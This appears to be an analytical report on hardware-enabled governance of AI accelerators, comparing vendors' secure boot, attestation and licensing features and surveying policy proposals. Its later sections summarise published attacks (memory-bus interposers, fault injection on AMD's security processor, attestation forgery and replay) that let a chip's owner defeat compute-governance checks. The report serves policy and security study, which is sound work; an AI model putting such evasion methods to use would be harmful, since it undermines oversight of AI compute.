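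The regulator does have some leverage if Huawei wants to sell in its market, since it could make the reports a condition of import. But it would have to take Huawei's word about what the firmware does and whether copies of the chips' keys exist. The United States has little such leverage because it restricts business with Huawei, and it would have more reason to doubt the answers. A function on Ascend chips is therefore mostly out of reach for a foreign government acting alone, even if the silicon is adequate.

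The same arrangement is an advantage for China's own government, which has legal power over Huawei and could order usage reports or licences for Ascend chips in Chinese data centres. It could also order them for exported chips, which is presumably why a foreign buyer might object, much as Chinese authorities have objected to tracking in imported American chips. Huawei's *Change Description* for an earlier Kunpeng release mentions support for a "customer TEE license", a small hint that Huawei already has some licensing machinery. Huawei doesn't explain the term there, and it applies to confidential computing on the CPU, not to Ascend.

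A mutual agreement would need something in between, where each country accepts evidence from chips that the other country's companies make. Inspectors could certify each chip's key on delivery, as in the Open Compute Project's scheme. Both sides could read the firmware's source code and compile it themselves to learn which hash to expect.

The hash would reveal a later firmware change but would not block it. Blocking it would require a second signature from the other side, and Caliptra can check two signatures at start-up. Dhar and colleagues describe only the manufacturer's signature on the 910A. If the check is in the chip's permanent boot code, adding a second one would require new silicon. Inspectors would also have to trust that the boot code measures firmware accurately and that no copies of the keys exist, which would probably require access to the factory and to sample chips. Huawei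 has accepted outside evaluation of Kunpeng's boot firmware and security module under Common Criteria, so there is at least a precedent for asking to examine the equivalent parts of Ascend.

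## Cerebras and Groq and the limits of the public record

Huawei's researchers described the security module inside one Ascend chip, but general web searches turn up nothing comparable for Cerebras or Groq, two American companies whose chips are known for running trained models quickly. The public evidence about Cerebras comes mainly from its job advertisements, and that about Groq mainly from Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology in December 2025.

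Graphcore, a British company, has published much more. Its accelerator resembles Groq's in some ways, and the company built confidential computing into the silicon in 2020. Its experience is the best available guide to what Cerebras and Groq would have to build.

### Job advertisements from Cerebras

Cerebras makes one chip from a whole silicon wafer, while other companies cut a wafer into many chips. It sells the chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine, inside a complete system with its own control processors and Linux software.

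In June 2026 Cerebras advertised for someone to "drive secure boot, measured boot, and attestation strategies" (Cerebras, *Hardware / Low Level Security Engineer*, 2026). The job covers everything from the wafer-scale system to its host servers. In an undated advertisement, *Embedded Security Engineer*, Cerebras seeks someone to design secure boot, firmware authentication and root-of-trust infrastructure for the same platform. Cerebras wants experience with control processors from NXP or based on Arm designs, and specifically with NXP's secure-boot features, so the root of trust may end up in an ordinary control processor beside the wafer.

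Companies with good secure boot also hire people to maintain it, so these advertisements don't show that Cerebras lacks it. But Cerebras wants the embedded engineer to "architect" secure boot and the root of trust, which sounds more like designing them than maintaining them, and this is weak evidence that some of the work was unfinished at the time. The advertisements give no evidence that any of it has shipped.

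A general web search finds no statement from Cerebras that its systems ship with a root of trust, secure boot, device attestation or encryption of data in use. The company's manuals, patents and securities filings may contain more information, but for now all four features are best treated as undocumented.

This matters more than it would for a niche product, because OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems over several years. Cerebras also signed a deal with AWS in 2026, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). AWS's Nitro hardware might protect the servers around a wafer in an AWS data centre, as it does for Trainium, but its evidence would cover the server, not the wafer.

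### Groq's SOC 2 report

Groq calls its chips language processing units, or LPUs. According to workshop slides from Groq (2024), a compiler schedules a program's work, an assembler turns the result into machine code, and a runtime on the host loads it onto the LPU. Before the Nvidia deal, Groq sold LPUs on single cards and in servers and racks. A general web search found no public description of a root of trust, secure boot or device attestation for any of these products, although Groq's manuals and patents could contain one.

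TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a set of vendor profiles for corporate buyers, credits Groq with "SOC 2 Type II attestation". In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor gives an opinion on how a company handles security over some period, for instance who may log in and how staff respond to incidents. The report may well reassure a customer of Groq's cloud service, but it doesn't involve a key inside the chip and cannot show which firmware an LPU is running today.

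### Nvidia's Groq 3 racks

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its key staff without buying the company, as XPU.pub's *What the Heck is a Groq?* explains. The resulting product is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs that works beside Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack of GPUs. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the LPX was in full production. Groq, which still runs a cloud service, plans to operate LPX racks as an Nvidia partner.

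Since Nvidia puts a root of trust on its GPU dies, one might expect the LPU to have gained one too. Web searches find no statement from Nvidia either way:

- Nvidia's LPX product page covers speed and memory and mentions no security feature.
- Nvidia's page on the wider platform credits confidential computing to the NVL72 rack.
- NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch and several network cards. The guide is for networking parts, so the absence of the LPU means little.

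The timing gives some reason for doubt, because only about eight months passed between the licence and full production, and a new chip usually takes years. Groq had probably finished most of the design before Nvidia could add anything to the silicon. Nvidia could still have put a root of trust on the board, or Groq may already have had its own.

The tray around the LPUs is easier to assess. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, each tray holds a host CPU and either a ConnectX-9 network card or a BlueField-4, which is a network card with its own processors. The ConnectX-9 is on Nvidia's list of parts that can attest, so trays that use it contain at least one component with a documented identity. A verifier would have to infer the LPUs from the network card, much as it would have to infer Trainium chips from Nitro.

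Nvidia says the GPUs and LPUs jointly compute every layer of a model for each word fragment it generates. So a tenant's partly processed data must continually cross between the NVL72 and LPX racks. If the LPX is outside the trusted environment, the data lose the NVL72's protection when they reach the LPUs. The tenant might have to do without the LPX to keep the whole job confidential.

### What the unusual designs make easier

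Cerebras says one wafer does the work of dozens of GPUs. If so, a register of chips would need one key for each wafer instead of dozens for the equivalent GPUs. Traffic between the wafer's cores also stays on the silicon, so nobody can intercept it by tapping a cable.

Groq's design, unlike Cerebras's, increases the number of devices needed to run a large model. Each Groq 3 LPU has only 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, so a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 140 of them. Each LPU would need its own identity, and the links between LPUs would need protection from anyone with access to the rack.

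On-chip memory removes one target for an attacker with physical access, who can insert a device between a CPU and its memory modules but not between a processor and memory on the same die. The advantage over GPUs is smaller because their main memory already sits inside the chip package.

The advantage is incomplete in an LPX rack because the rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, which Nvidia says is for "large models and workloads". ServeTheHome reports up to 128 gigabytes for each tray's host processor, or about 4 terabytes across 32 trays. The rest presumably belongs to other logic on the trays. Any model weights that pass through this memory need encryption there.

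Groq's fixed schedule is perhaps its most interesting feature. Its compiler decides in advance what the chip will run at each step. On an ordinary GPU, software on the host makes these decisions during the job, which gives a dishonest host many chances to interfere. A fixed schedule could also help an outsider check a report of what the chip ran. Graphcore's chip also has a fixed schedule and on-chip memory, and Graphcore's engineers worked out how to use them for security.

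### How Graphcore's trusted extensions work

Graphcore calls its accelerator an intelligence processing unit, or IPU. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), a joint project between Graphcore and Microsoft Research. The project used the GC200 chip, which has 1,472 small cores with about 900 megabytes of memory beside them.

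They made two main additions to the silicon. The first is a "trusted mode", in which the host can no longer read or change the IPU's memory and settings. The only way out is a reset that wipes the memory and the keys. The second is a set of four encryption engines between the cores and the PCIe link. Each engine handles 16 gigabytes per second, so together they can keep up with the link. The additions take up less than 1% of the chip and required no changes to the cores.

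The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the board, an off-the-shelf part from STMicroelectronics. A training job between parties that don't trust each other or the cloud company goes like this:

1. The model developer compiles the job into a finished program and a manifest that describes it. The developer encrypts the program, the data providers encrypt their data, and they all upload the results to the untrusted server.
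2. The host asks for a trusted environment. The microcontroller switches the IPU into trusted mode, wipes its memory and measures its settings.
3. The microcontroller signs an attestation report that covers the settings, the manifest and the identities of the parties. Each party checks the report and then sends its decryption keys in a form that only this microcontroller can read.
4. The microcontroller puts the keys into the encryption engines and a small loader onto every core. The loaders fetch the program, and the engines decrypt it on its way into the chip.
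5. The IPU trains the model and encrypts it on the way out.

The fixed schedule matters from step 4 onwards. Programs and data arrive in blocks of up to a kilobyte, each with a number that the compiler assigned. The compiler has also fixed the order of the blocks, so each core can check that they arrive in that order. If the host repeats a block or swaps two, the core raises an alarm. Encryption alone would not detect this, since each block is genuine.

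The design also leaks less information through timing. One job has the whole chip to itself, and reading on-chip memory always takes the same time. The host can time a whole batch of data, but not the individual layers of the model.

The parties still have to trust the compiler to translate the model correctly. Vaswani and colleagues suggest that each party review the source code, compile it independently and confirm that the result matches. A regulator could do the same if the model's owner were willing to show it the code.

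### A stable identity through firmware updates

Like Google's Titan, Graphcore's microcontroller generates its own secret. It derives three keys:

identity key ← secret

platform key ← secret + hash of the changeable bootloader

attestation key ← secret + hash of the changeable bootloader + hash of the main firmware

As usual with DICE, a bootloader update changes the platform key, and Graphcore can't certify the new key in advance because it doesn't know the secret. Instead, the identity key, which never changes, signs each new platform key. A similar arrangement would be useful to anyone keeping a long-term register of chips.

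However, the bootloader itself uses the identity key, so a malicious bootloader could certify a false firmware version and pass itself off as an approved one. The main defence is that the microcontroller runs only bootloaders that Graphcore has signed. Vaswani and colleagues also describe a safer variant that moves the certification step into permanent code, which would make that code more complicated.

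### What it cost and what was missing

The peer-reviewed version, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023), gives an overhead below 5% in its summary. That figure holds for ResNet-110, the largest of the three image models trained, which took 1,123 seconds with ITX and 1,089 without, a difference of 3%. The overhead for the smallest model was 58%.

About 96% of the overhead came from setting up and closing down the trusted environment, and only 4% came from encryption during the run. Half a minute of setup hardly matters in a training run that lasts for weeks. The IPU was also 13 to 17 times faster than a 48-core AMD virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP.

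These tests used a single IPU on a development board, running at reduced speed on tiny images. The prototype did not encrypt the links between IPUs, and its root of trust communicated with the IPU over exposed wiring. Vaswani and colleagues say a later chip could fix both problems by adding more encryption engines and moving the root of trust onto the die.

The most important gap for attestation was in the software. The loader was supposed to hash the decrypted program so that the microcontroller could compare the hash with the manifest, but this check had not been implemented. Serious attempts to break the hardware were also left for future work.

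### What became of it

The 2022 paper and its 2023 version both say that "significant work remains" before production. No public evidence shows that ITX ever shipped in a commercial product. By 2023, only one of the twelve authors was still listed at Graphcore, down from four a year earlier.

A deal with Microsoft fell through, American export rules pushed Graphcore out of China, and the company was close to bankruptcy in 2023, according to Tweakers' *Britse AI-chipfabrikant Graphcore wordt overgenomen door SoftBank*. SoftBank bought it in July 2024 (Reuters, *Japan's SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore*, 2024). Jon Peddie Research's *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank* describes a new chip, Izanagi, that Graphcore is developing with Ampere, another SoftBank company. Whether Izanagi includes any of ITX is undocumented.

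Microsoft got confidential AI from Nvidia instead. In November 2023 it previewed confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, according to Redmondmag's *Azure Confidential AI* (2023). Nvidia's design follows much the same principles as ITX but, unlike ITX, needs a trusted environment on the CPU. Graphcore probably didn't sell enough chips to justify finishing ITX. Nothing in this history suggests that it failed for technical reasons.

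### What Cerebras and Groq would still have to add

Graphcore's fixed schedule and on-chip memory made ITX simpler, but Graphcore still had to add a secret key, a check on firmware signatures and a certificate authority. Cerebras and Groq would have to do the same if they don't have them already. Like Nvidia's confidential mode, ITX did not prevent the host from refusing a job or cutting it off.

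Graphcore had to change the IPU itself to shut out the host, so Cerebras or Groq could not add a similar trusted mode to chips already in use unless the silicon had suitable controls. Adding a basic identity takes much less work. Graphcore's came from an ordinary microcontroller on the board, and a similar part could give a Cerebras or Groq machine a key and report on firmware that it had checked, at least in new machines.

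That identity would belong to the board, so it would not carry over if one of Groq's small LPUs were moved to another machine. This is probably less of a problem for Cerebras, because its wafer depends on a system built around it and would be much harder to run anywhere else.

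## What a governance function needs from a chip, and what counts as no redesign

"Without redesign" needs a more exact meaning. A chip designer would say that adding a security microcontroller to the board of a Cerebras or Groq machine involves no redesign. A government that wants to track machines already running in a data centre abroad would disagree, because somebody would have to replace the boards.

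### Four levels of change

Governance functions can require four levels of change, starting with the least disruptive:

1. A new service uses attestation that the machine already offers. A regulator could set up a server that checks the signed documents from AWS's Trn2 instances. AMD could publish the files that outsiders need to check an Instinct GPU.
2. The vendor writes and signs new firmware for existing hardware. Huawei's GuardAIn prototype did roughly this on an Ascend 910A.
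3. The vendor changes the board or the host processor but keeps the same accelerator silicon.
4. The vendor designs new silicon, as Graphcore did for its trusted mode.

Only the first two are clearly "no redesign", because they can reach chips that customers already have. The second is limited because new firmware can't create a protected place for a key on a chip that lacks one, and an owner who suspects what an update does may decline to install it.

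### TPU 8tx as a test of the third level

Google's TPU 8tx, which pairs the silicon of the TPU 8t with an AMD host, shows why the third level is harder to classify. Google announced it seven months after Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduced the 8t. Tom's Hardware quotes Google as saying that new systems like this take "a matter of months rather than years". TechRadar, citing ServeTheHome, reports that the swap was practical partly because the TPU connects to its host over standard PCIe and AMD's processor has a matching interface.

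Ironwood, the previous TPU generation, has an on-chip root of trust, according to TechRadar's *Google's most powerful supercomputer ever has a combined memory of 1.77PB*. Google would have had little reason to remove it from the 8t, which makes it more likely that the newer chip already had the security functions the AMD host needed.

For Google this is no redesign. For anyone who already has 8t machines, it means new host hardware.

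A more serious problem for governance is that an owner who disliked a rule enforced by the AMD host could in principle move the TPUs to another host. AMD describes the system verifying the TPU but not the TPU verifying its host, and the same chip also works with the Arm host. To prevent such a move, the TPU's own firmware would have to refuse unapproved hosts. A change at the third level could therefore add a function to future machines, but it would probably also need new accelerator firmware to bind an owner.

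### Eight premises

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a licence that could arrive as a firmware update within a year, on chips with certain "relatively common" security features. Identity, location and usage reports make further demands. Taken together, the functions rest on eight premises, and each one can fail separately:

1. The chip has a secret key that no other chip has. If eight GPUs on a board share one key, their owner could sell one of them and the board might still answer for all eight.
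2. The chip runs only signed firmware and refuses withdrawn versions. Suppose the vendor adds a licence check in June. Without rollback protection, the owner reinstalls the May version, whose signature is still valid, and the check is gone.
3. An outsider can verify the evidence. A regulator might receive a report signed by one of Google's Titan chips. Without access to Google's registry of keys, it couldn't tell whether the signature came from a Titan or from somebody's laptop.
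4. A trusted component sees the relevant quantity. AWS could put a traffic counter in its Nitro Cards to detect large training runs, but the counter would miss whatever Trainium chips exchange over NeuronLink.
5. A trusted component can refuse or slow the work. Otherwise a smuggled chip could report its location quite accurately and carry on training.
6. The chip has a clock or counter that the owner cannot reset. If a 30-day licence relies on the host for the date, the owner can set the host's clock back every month. Counting completed work avoids the need for a date, but the count has to survive a power cut.
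7. The mechanism holds against the owner. Someone who extracts a chip's key could put it in a simulator at an approved address, which would then pass the location checks while the chip works elsewhere.
8. Whoever signs the firmware is willing to add the function, or the law requires it. Groq's key staff have moved to Nvidia, in a deal that Lupa.cz's *Podívejte se, co asi budí šéfa Nvidie ze spaní* values at $20 billion. If Groq's older cards accept only signed firmware and nobody will sign an update for them, nobody can add a function to them.

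The first premise depends on what happens to the chip before it is sold. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* reports that as many as ten parties may get access to a chip between manufacture and use. The service that later checks the chip's attestation relies on a database of keys collected during manufacturing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences against tampering in chip design and production and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. A regulator who distrusts the vendor would therefore need several kinds of evidence about the factory.

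Few functions need all eight premises. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. Verification doesn't require the fifth premise, because a government can respond to a violation with fines or a ban on further sales. A licence requires the fifth premise and usually the sixth.

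### The case for using what exists

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the American security think tank CNAS, makes the best-known argument for building on existing hardware. They say that much of the required functionality is already widely deployed, and that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia sell chips with many of the features. For example, iPhones block unauthorised applications, Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres, and some online games use a TPM to catch cheats.

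The iPhone is the most relevant of these examples, because Apple enforces the rule on a device that someone else owns. Google's checks show that attestation works at scale, but Google wants them to work. Only AMD, of the six vendors compared here, is on the list of sellers.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence, so owners couldn't keep using a chip while declining updates. According to the report, current AI chips already have some parts of this design, and firms could probably add the rest with moderate effort. Protection against physical tampering is the hard part, because commercial security features usually aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. The report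 estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years.

They propose starting before the module is finished. Vendors could first add a simple licence to the firmware of chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident hardware would come next. It shows lasting traces of interference, so it works well with occasional inspections. Fully tamper-proof chips, which would need fewer inspections, would come later. They distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, because the protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. It is much easier to secure chips against a cloud company that fears losing its supply than against a military laboratory that has already lost it.

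Later proposals focus on giving vendors a reason to do the work. CNAS (December 2024) recommended public research funding and a promise to exempt hardware with a defined set of security features from new export restrictions. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing additional exports of chips that earn a "High Security" certificate, with location checks and metering among the possible mechanisms. These incentives would suit AMD, which sells chips abroad, better than Google or AWS, which mostly rent theirs out.

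RAND's 2024 working paper on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms examines designs including a licence that works offline and a "fixed set" that keeps chips from joining large clusters. The two designs have different requirements. A fixed set has no obvious need for a clock but needs a trusted component that controls the links between chips.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists open problems: protection against physical attack, possibly by states; the privacy of chip owners; and the variety of chip designs and networks. Because of that variety, a fixed set for Trainium would have to control NeuronLink, while one for AMD would have to control Infinity Fabric and one for Huawei's newer clusters UnifiedBus. Each vendor would need to repeat most of the work, and a regulator would need to check each version separately.

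### The case for a separate guarantee processor

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes much stronger hardware, called "flexHEG" mechanisms, that vendors would add to AI accelerators. The main component is a guarantee processor on the device, which checks what the accelerator does against agreed rules.

*flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two requirements. The first is that nobody can bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The second is that decision-makers can change the rules without new hardware, so the processor must be able to run general-purpose programs. A rule might limit the type or size of a computation, or require a licence.

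Existing accelerators come closer to meeting the second requirement than the first, because vendors can change the rules through signed firmware but don't claim their chips can withstand serious physical attacks.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the greatest advantage of a guarantee processor in international agreements, where it would support verifiable claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past. Rival governments would have good reason to want a promise that a chip will never take part in a training run above some size. Attestation alone can't support that promise, which also requires a component that would block the work and that the owner couldn't later remove.

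A guarantee processor is also a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks throughout future chips. Each block would check for a current authorisation, so an attacker could no longer concentrate on one weak point. The same researchers had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch as the fastest option, but they now warn that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat it.

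Both designs belong to the fourth level, so neither would apply to chips that customers already have. The two cases conflict less than they first appear to. Aarne helped write both the CNAS report and the flexHEG proposals, and both accept that today's hardware is too weak against a determined owner. The remaining dispute is over how much a weaker function is worth in the meantime. It seems worth having where inspectors can visit or the owner has a lot to lose, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty between governments that expect each other to cheat.

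### Objections to built-in controls

Chip makers object that a control inside a chip is also a weakness. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them too. Critics often cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages.

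Much of this argument concerns the Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, which might include regular location checks through a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Such a law would satisfy the eighth premise for American exporters but would not bind Huawei.

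The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that a location check, unlike the Clipper Chip, gives nobody a way to decrypt messages. This answers the fear of surveillance well, but it is less convincing on security, at least for functions that go beyond location. If a licence can switch off thousands of chips, someone who steals the licensing key might be able to do the same. Vendors that sign firmware already carry part of this risk, since a malicious update could also disable a chip. A service that only reads existing attestation adds much less risk.

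CSIS's *Trusted Chips* raises doubts about feasibility and commercial incentives. It estimates that on-chip security features are technically impossible for much of the 70 to 80 percent of the semiconductor market made up of parts such as sensors and power chips, which lack the necessary computing ability and memory. That is a strong argument against a rule for all chips, but AI accelerators have plenty of both. The doubt about incentives still applies to AI accelerators, because buyers pay for protection from their cloud company and few would pay extra for a chip that reports on them.

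### The six vendors against the premises

In the table, "documented" means the vendor publicly claims the feature for the accelerator itself. "Partly documented" means the public evidence covers only the surrounding server, only part of the premise, or only research. "Absent" requires positive evidence that the feature is missing.

The quantity in the fourth premise is the amount of computation. AWS's control plane tracks which instances it has started, but that is only a rough guide to how much the chips have computed. Google's mark for resistance to the owner reflects its claim that the machines in Private AI Compute are hardened against physical theft of data, and Huawei's reflects the security module in its Kunpeng CPU. Neither shows that the accelerator would withstand its owner. Google's mark for outside verification describes TPUs in use today, because Google has not yet explained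 who will receive the evidence from the 8tx.

| Premise | Google | AWS | AMD | Huawei | Cerebras | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Key unique to the chip | Partly documented | Undocumented | Documented (MI455X) | Partly documented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| 2. Signed firmware with rollback protection | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
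| 3. Evidence an outsider can verify | Absent | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| 4. Trusted component that sees the quantity | Partly documented | Partly documented | Undocumented | Partly documented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| 5. Power to refuse or slow work | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
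| 6. Reliable clock or counter | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| 7. Resistance to the owner | Partly documented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Partly documented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| 8. Signing party willing or legally bound | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |

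## How well the features hold against the chip's owner

An owner who wants to escape a governance function has more access to the hardware than other attackers do. The owner can keep a server on a workbench for months, ruin some chips and buy more, vary the voltage, cut the network cable and decline updates. The owner also controls the site's guards and cameras. By comparison, a data-centre technician who wants to steal a customer's records might get an hour alone with one machine and then has to put it back looking normal, and a remote intruder never touches the machine.

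The attacks described below target the CPUs that host accelerators, not the TPU, Trainium, Instinct or Ascend chips themselves. Anyone can buy a server CPU and take it apart, whereas Google and AWS mostly keep their accelerators in their own buildings. The results therefore show how well some heavily studied security hardware resists its owner, but the accelerators could do better or worse.

### What the vendors leave out

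AMD does not design SEV-SNP to stop physical attacks. The same cloud company usually hosts the hardware and runs the hypervisor. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD therefore treats that company as hostile when it runs the hypervisor but trusts it, as the hardware's host, not to probe the memory wiring, disturb the chip's voltage or open the package. Side channels (leaks through timing and similar effects) are also out of scope, as is a simple refusal to run the virtual machine. An owner who wanted to escape a rule would probably start with these exclusions.

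Google Cloud states no such exclusion in its 2024 account of its server hardware. It considers an insider who freezes a memory module and carries it out of the building, plugs a malicious device into a server, or attaches a debugging tool to the motherboard. Google's boards leave out unneeded connectors and can signal when somebody inserts or removes something. Google also designed the system to identify and isolate a compromised chip. These are sensible defences against a technician, but the alerts go to Google, so they would not warn anyone else if Google itself tampered with the chips.

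Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, an outside review, assumes that AWS's hypervisor behaves correctly and isn't malicious, and puts the attacker in the customer's own instance. An enclave even relies on the hypervisor for the time.

### A circuit board between the processor and its memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the wires between a CPU and its memory modules. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and the motherboard.

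The CPU encrypts whatever it writes to these modules. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that current server CPUs use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Intel's older PC chips used stronger encryption, but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

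KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, the cheapest of the three attacks. The second, WireTap, broke SGX, an older Intel environment that protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham and others | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private firm |
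| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | The motherboard, briefly | The server | The server and its operating system |
| Result | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD | Intel SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys; a program's signing keys on AMD |
| Vendor response | AMD and Intel: out of scope | Intel: out of scope | AMD and Intel: out of scope |

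Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and say that hobbyists could do the same, so the old defence that these attacks need an expensive laboratory no longer holds. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That is a real obstacle for an outside attacker, but the chip's owner already has this control.

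The damage was worse on Intel, where Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that could sign a report for a machine with no protection switched on, and the report would pass as genuine. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest countermeasure in place. A regulator might want to run its own metering program in such a virtual machine, but the owner could extract the program's key and forge the meter readings.

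AMD planned no fix for either attack that affected it. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, although it says an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position after *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how existing CPUs encrypt memory.

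AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks. After BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used altered memory modules, AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* announced new firmware and recommended modules with locked configuration data. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's firmware now checks for this kind of tampering at start-up and includes the result in the attestation report. The check runs only at start-up, so Battering RAM gets around it by changing its behaviour later.

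None of the three attacks transfers directly to an accelerator whose working memory sits inside the chip package. An owner would have to open the package, which takes more skill and risks damaging the chip. The host computer's memory modules remain exposed.

### Attacks on AMD's security processor

In 2021 a group at the Technical University of Berlin used fault injection to attack the security processor in AMD's server CPUs. They disturbed its voltage during start-up and got it to accept firmware that AMD had not signed. This let them extract secret seeds, which are used to derive the attestation keys, from three generations of AMD processors.

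AMD replied that the attack had little practical importance because it needs physical access to the server. Robert Buhren, one of the researchers, disagreed, saying in TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* that the attacker needs access to an EPYC processor, but not necessarily the victim's. His point matters more here because an owner has plenty of processors to practise on.

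SEV-SNP is meant to limit the damage from a stolen signing key. Each processor derives a separate key for each firmware version from a root seed, and nobody can derive a newer version's key from an older one. If a key leaks, AMD can issue an update and verifiers can require the new version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed on Milan, the third EPYC generation, without opening the machine. With the seed, an owner can forge that processor's reports for any firmware version, including future ones.

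AMD said in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But Shen and Qin point out that Milan's permanent boot code has no rollback protection, so a hostile owner can bring the old flaw back. They have also published the source code. The demonstration covers only Milan, and AMD's later generations may well have fixed the problem.

AMD responded differently to another physical attack reported by Shen, which runs unauthorised code on the security processor. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD says the attack is outside its threat model, but it fixed it anyway on EPYC generations from Milan to the current 9005 series. AMD seems to fix some excluded attacks when it can do so in firmware. However, it has promised nothing about such attacks, so a regulator would be relying on its goodwill.

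### Software flaws that an owner can use

An owner also has administrator rights, which are enough to exploit several serious flaws. In February 2025 AMD disclosed a flaw, found by Google researchers, in how its CPUs checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. The flaw let an administrator load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP's protection, and AMD rated it high severity. AMD had sent manufacturers fixes for most of the affected server chips in December 2024, and a virtual machine can check the attestation report to see whether its host has the fix.

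This check protects a tenant, but as with outdated GPU firmware, it doesn't stop an owner from leaving the flaw in place for its own work unless a regulator requires a current report for something the owner values.

More attacks followed in 2026:

- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), at ETH Zurich, presented Fabricked, which gives a hostile host access to a protected virtual machine's memory and also forges attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate with no physical access.
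- StackWarp lets a hostile host interfere with a program inside the virtual machine and recover a private key from it, according to The Hacker News (2026). AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025.
- In May AMD (2026) disclosed a missing lock that might let an administrator run code on the security processor. It issued firmware fixes.
- In August AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covered a flaw in the standard TPM code that could let a privileged attacker obtain credentials for a false attestation key. AMD lists its PC chips and small EPYC servers as affected. Other companies' TPMs could have the same problem if they use that code, which weakens the case for a TPM as an independent second check.

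### A broken host and an intact accelerator

Suppose a company has a TPU 8tx in its own building. The AMD processor beside the TPUs is from the EPYC 9005 generation, which is listed as affected by the microcode flaw. Google found that flaw, so it would be surprising if an 8tx shipped without the fix. Memory-bus attacks are harder to rule out, because TEE.fail worked on the same generation and AMD has no fix planned.

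If the company attacks the host this way, it may be able to read prompts and model weights in the host's memory. Any secret key inside the TPU would still be safe. But if the host checks the TPU and passes on the result, an outsider could no longer rely on that result. An outsider also couldn't rely on a usage limit enforced by software on the host.

An Instinct GPU that signs its own report resists its owner better. Even an owner with complete control of the host could not alter the GPU's firmware measurements without invalidating the signature. However, the owner could pass off a genuine report from one machine as another's. Chuang and colleagues did this with Nvidia hardware, without breaking Nvidia's key. They used forged Intel reports and a real Nvidia attestation from a different computer, then ran a supposedly protected job with no trusted environment. To prevent this, the evidence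 has to tie the accelerator to the particular host and job, and the component that makes the connection has to be trustworthy too.

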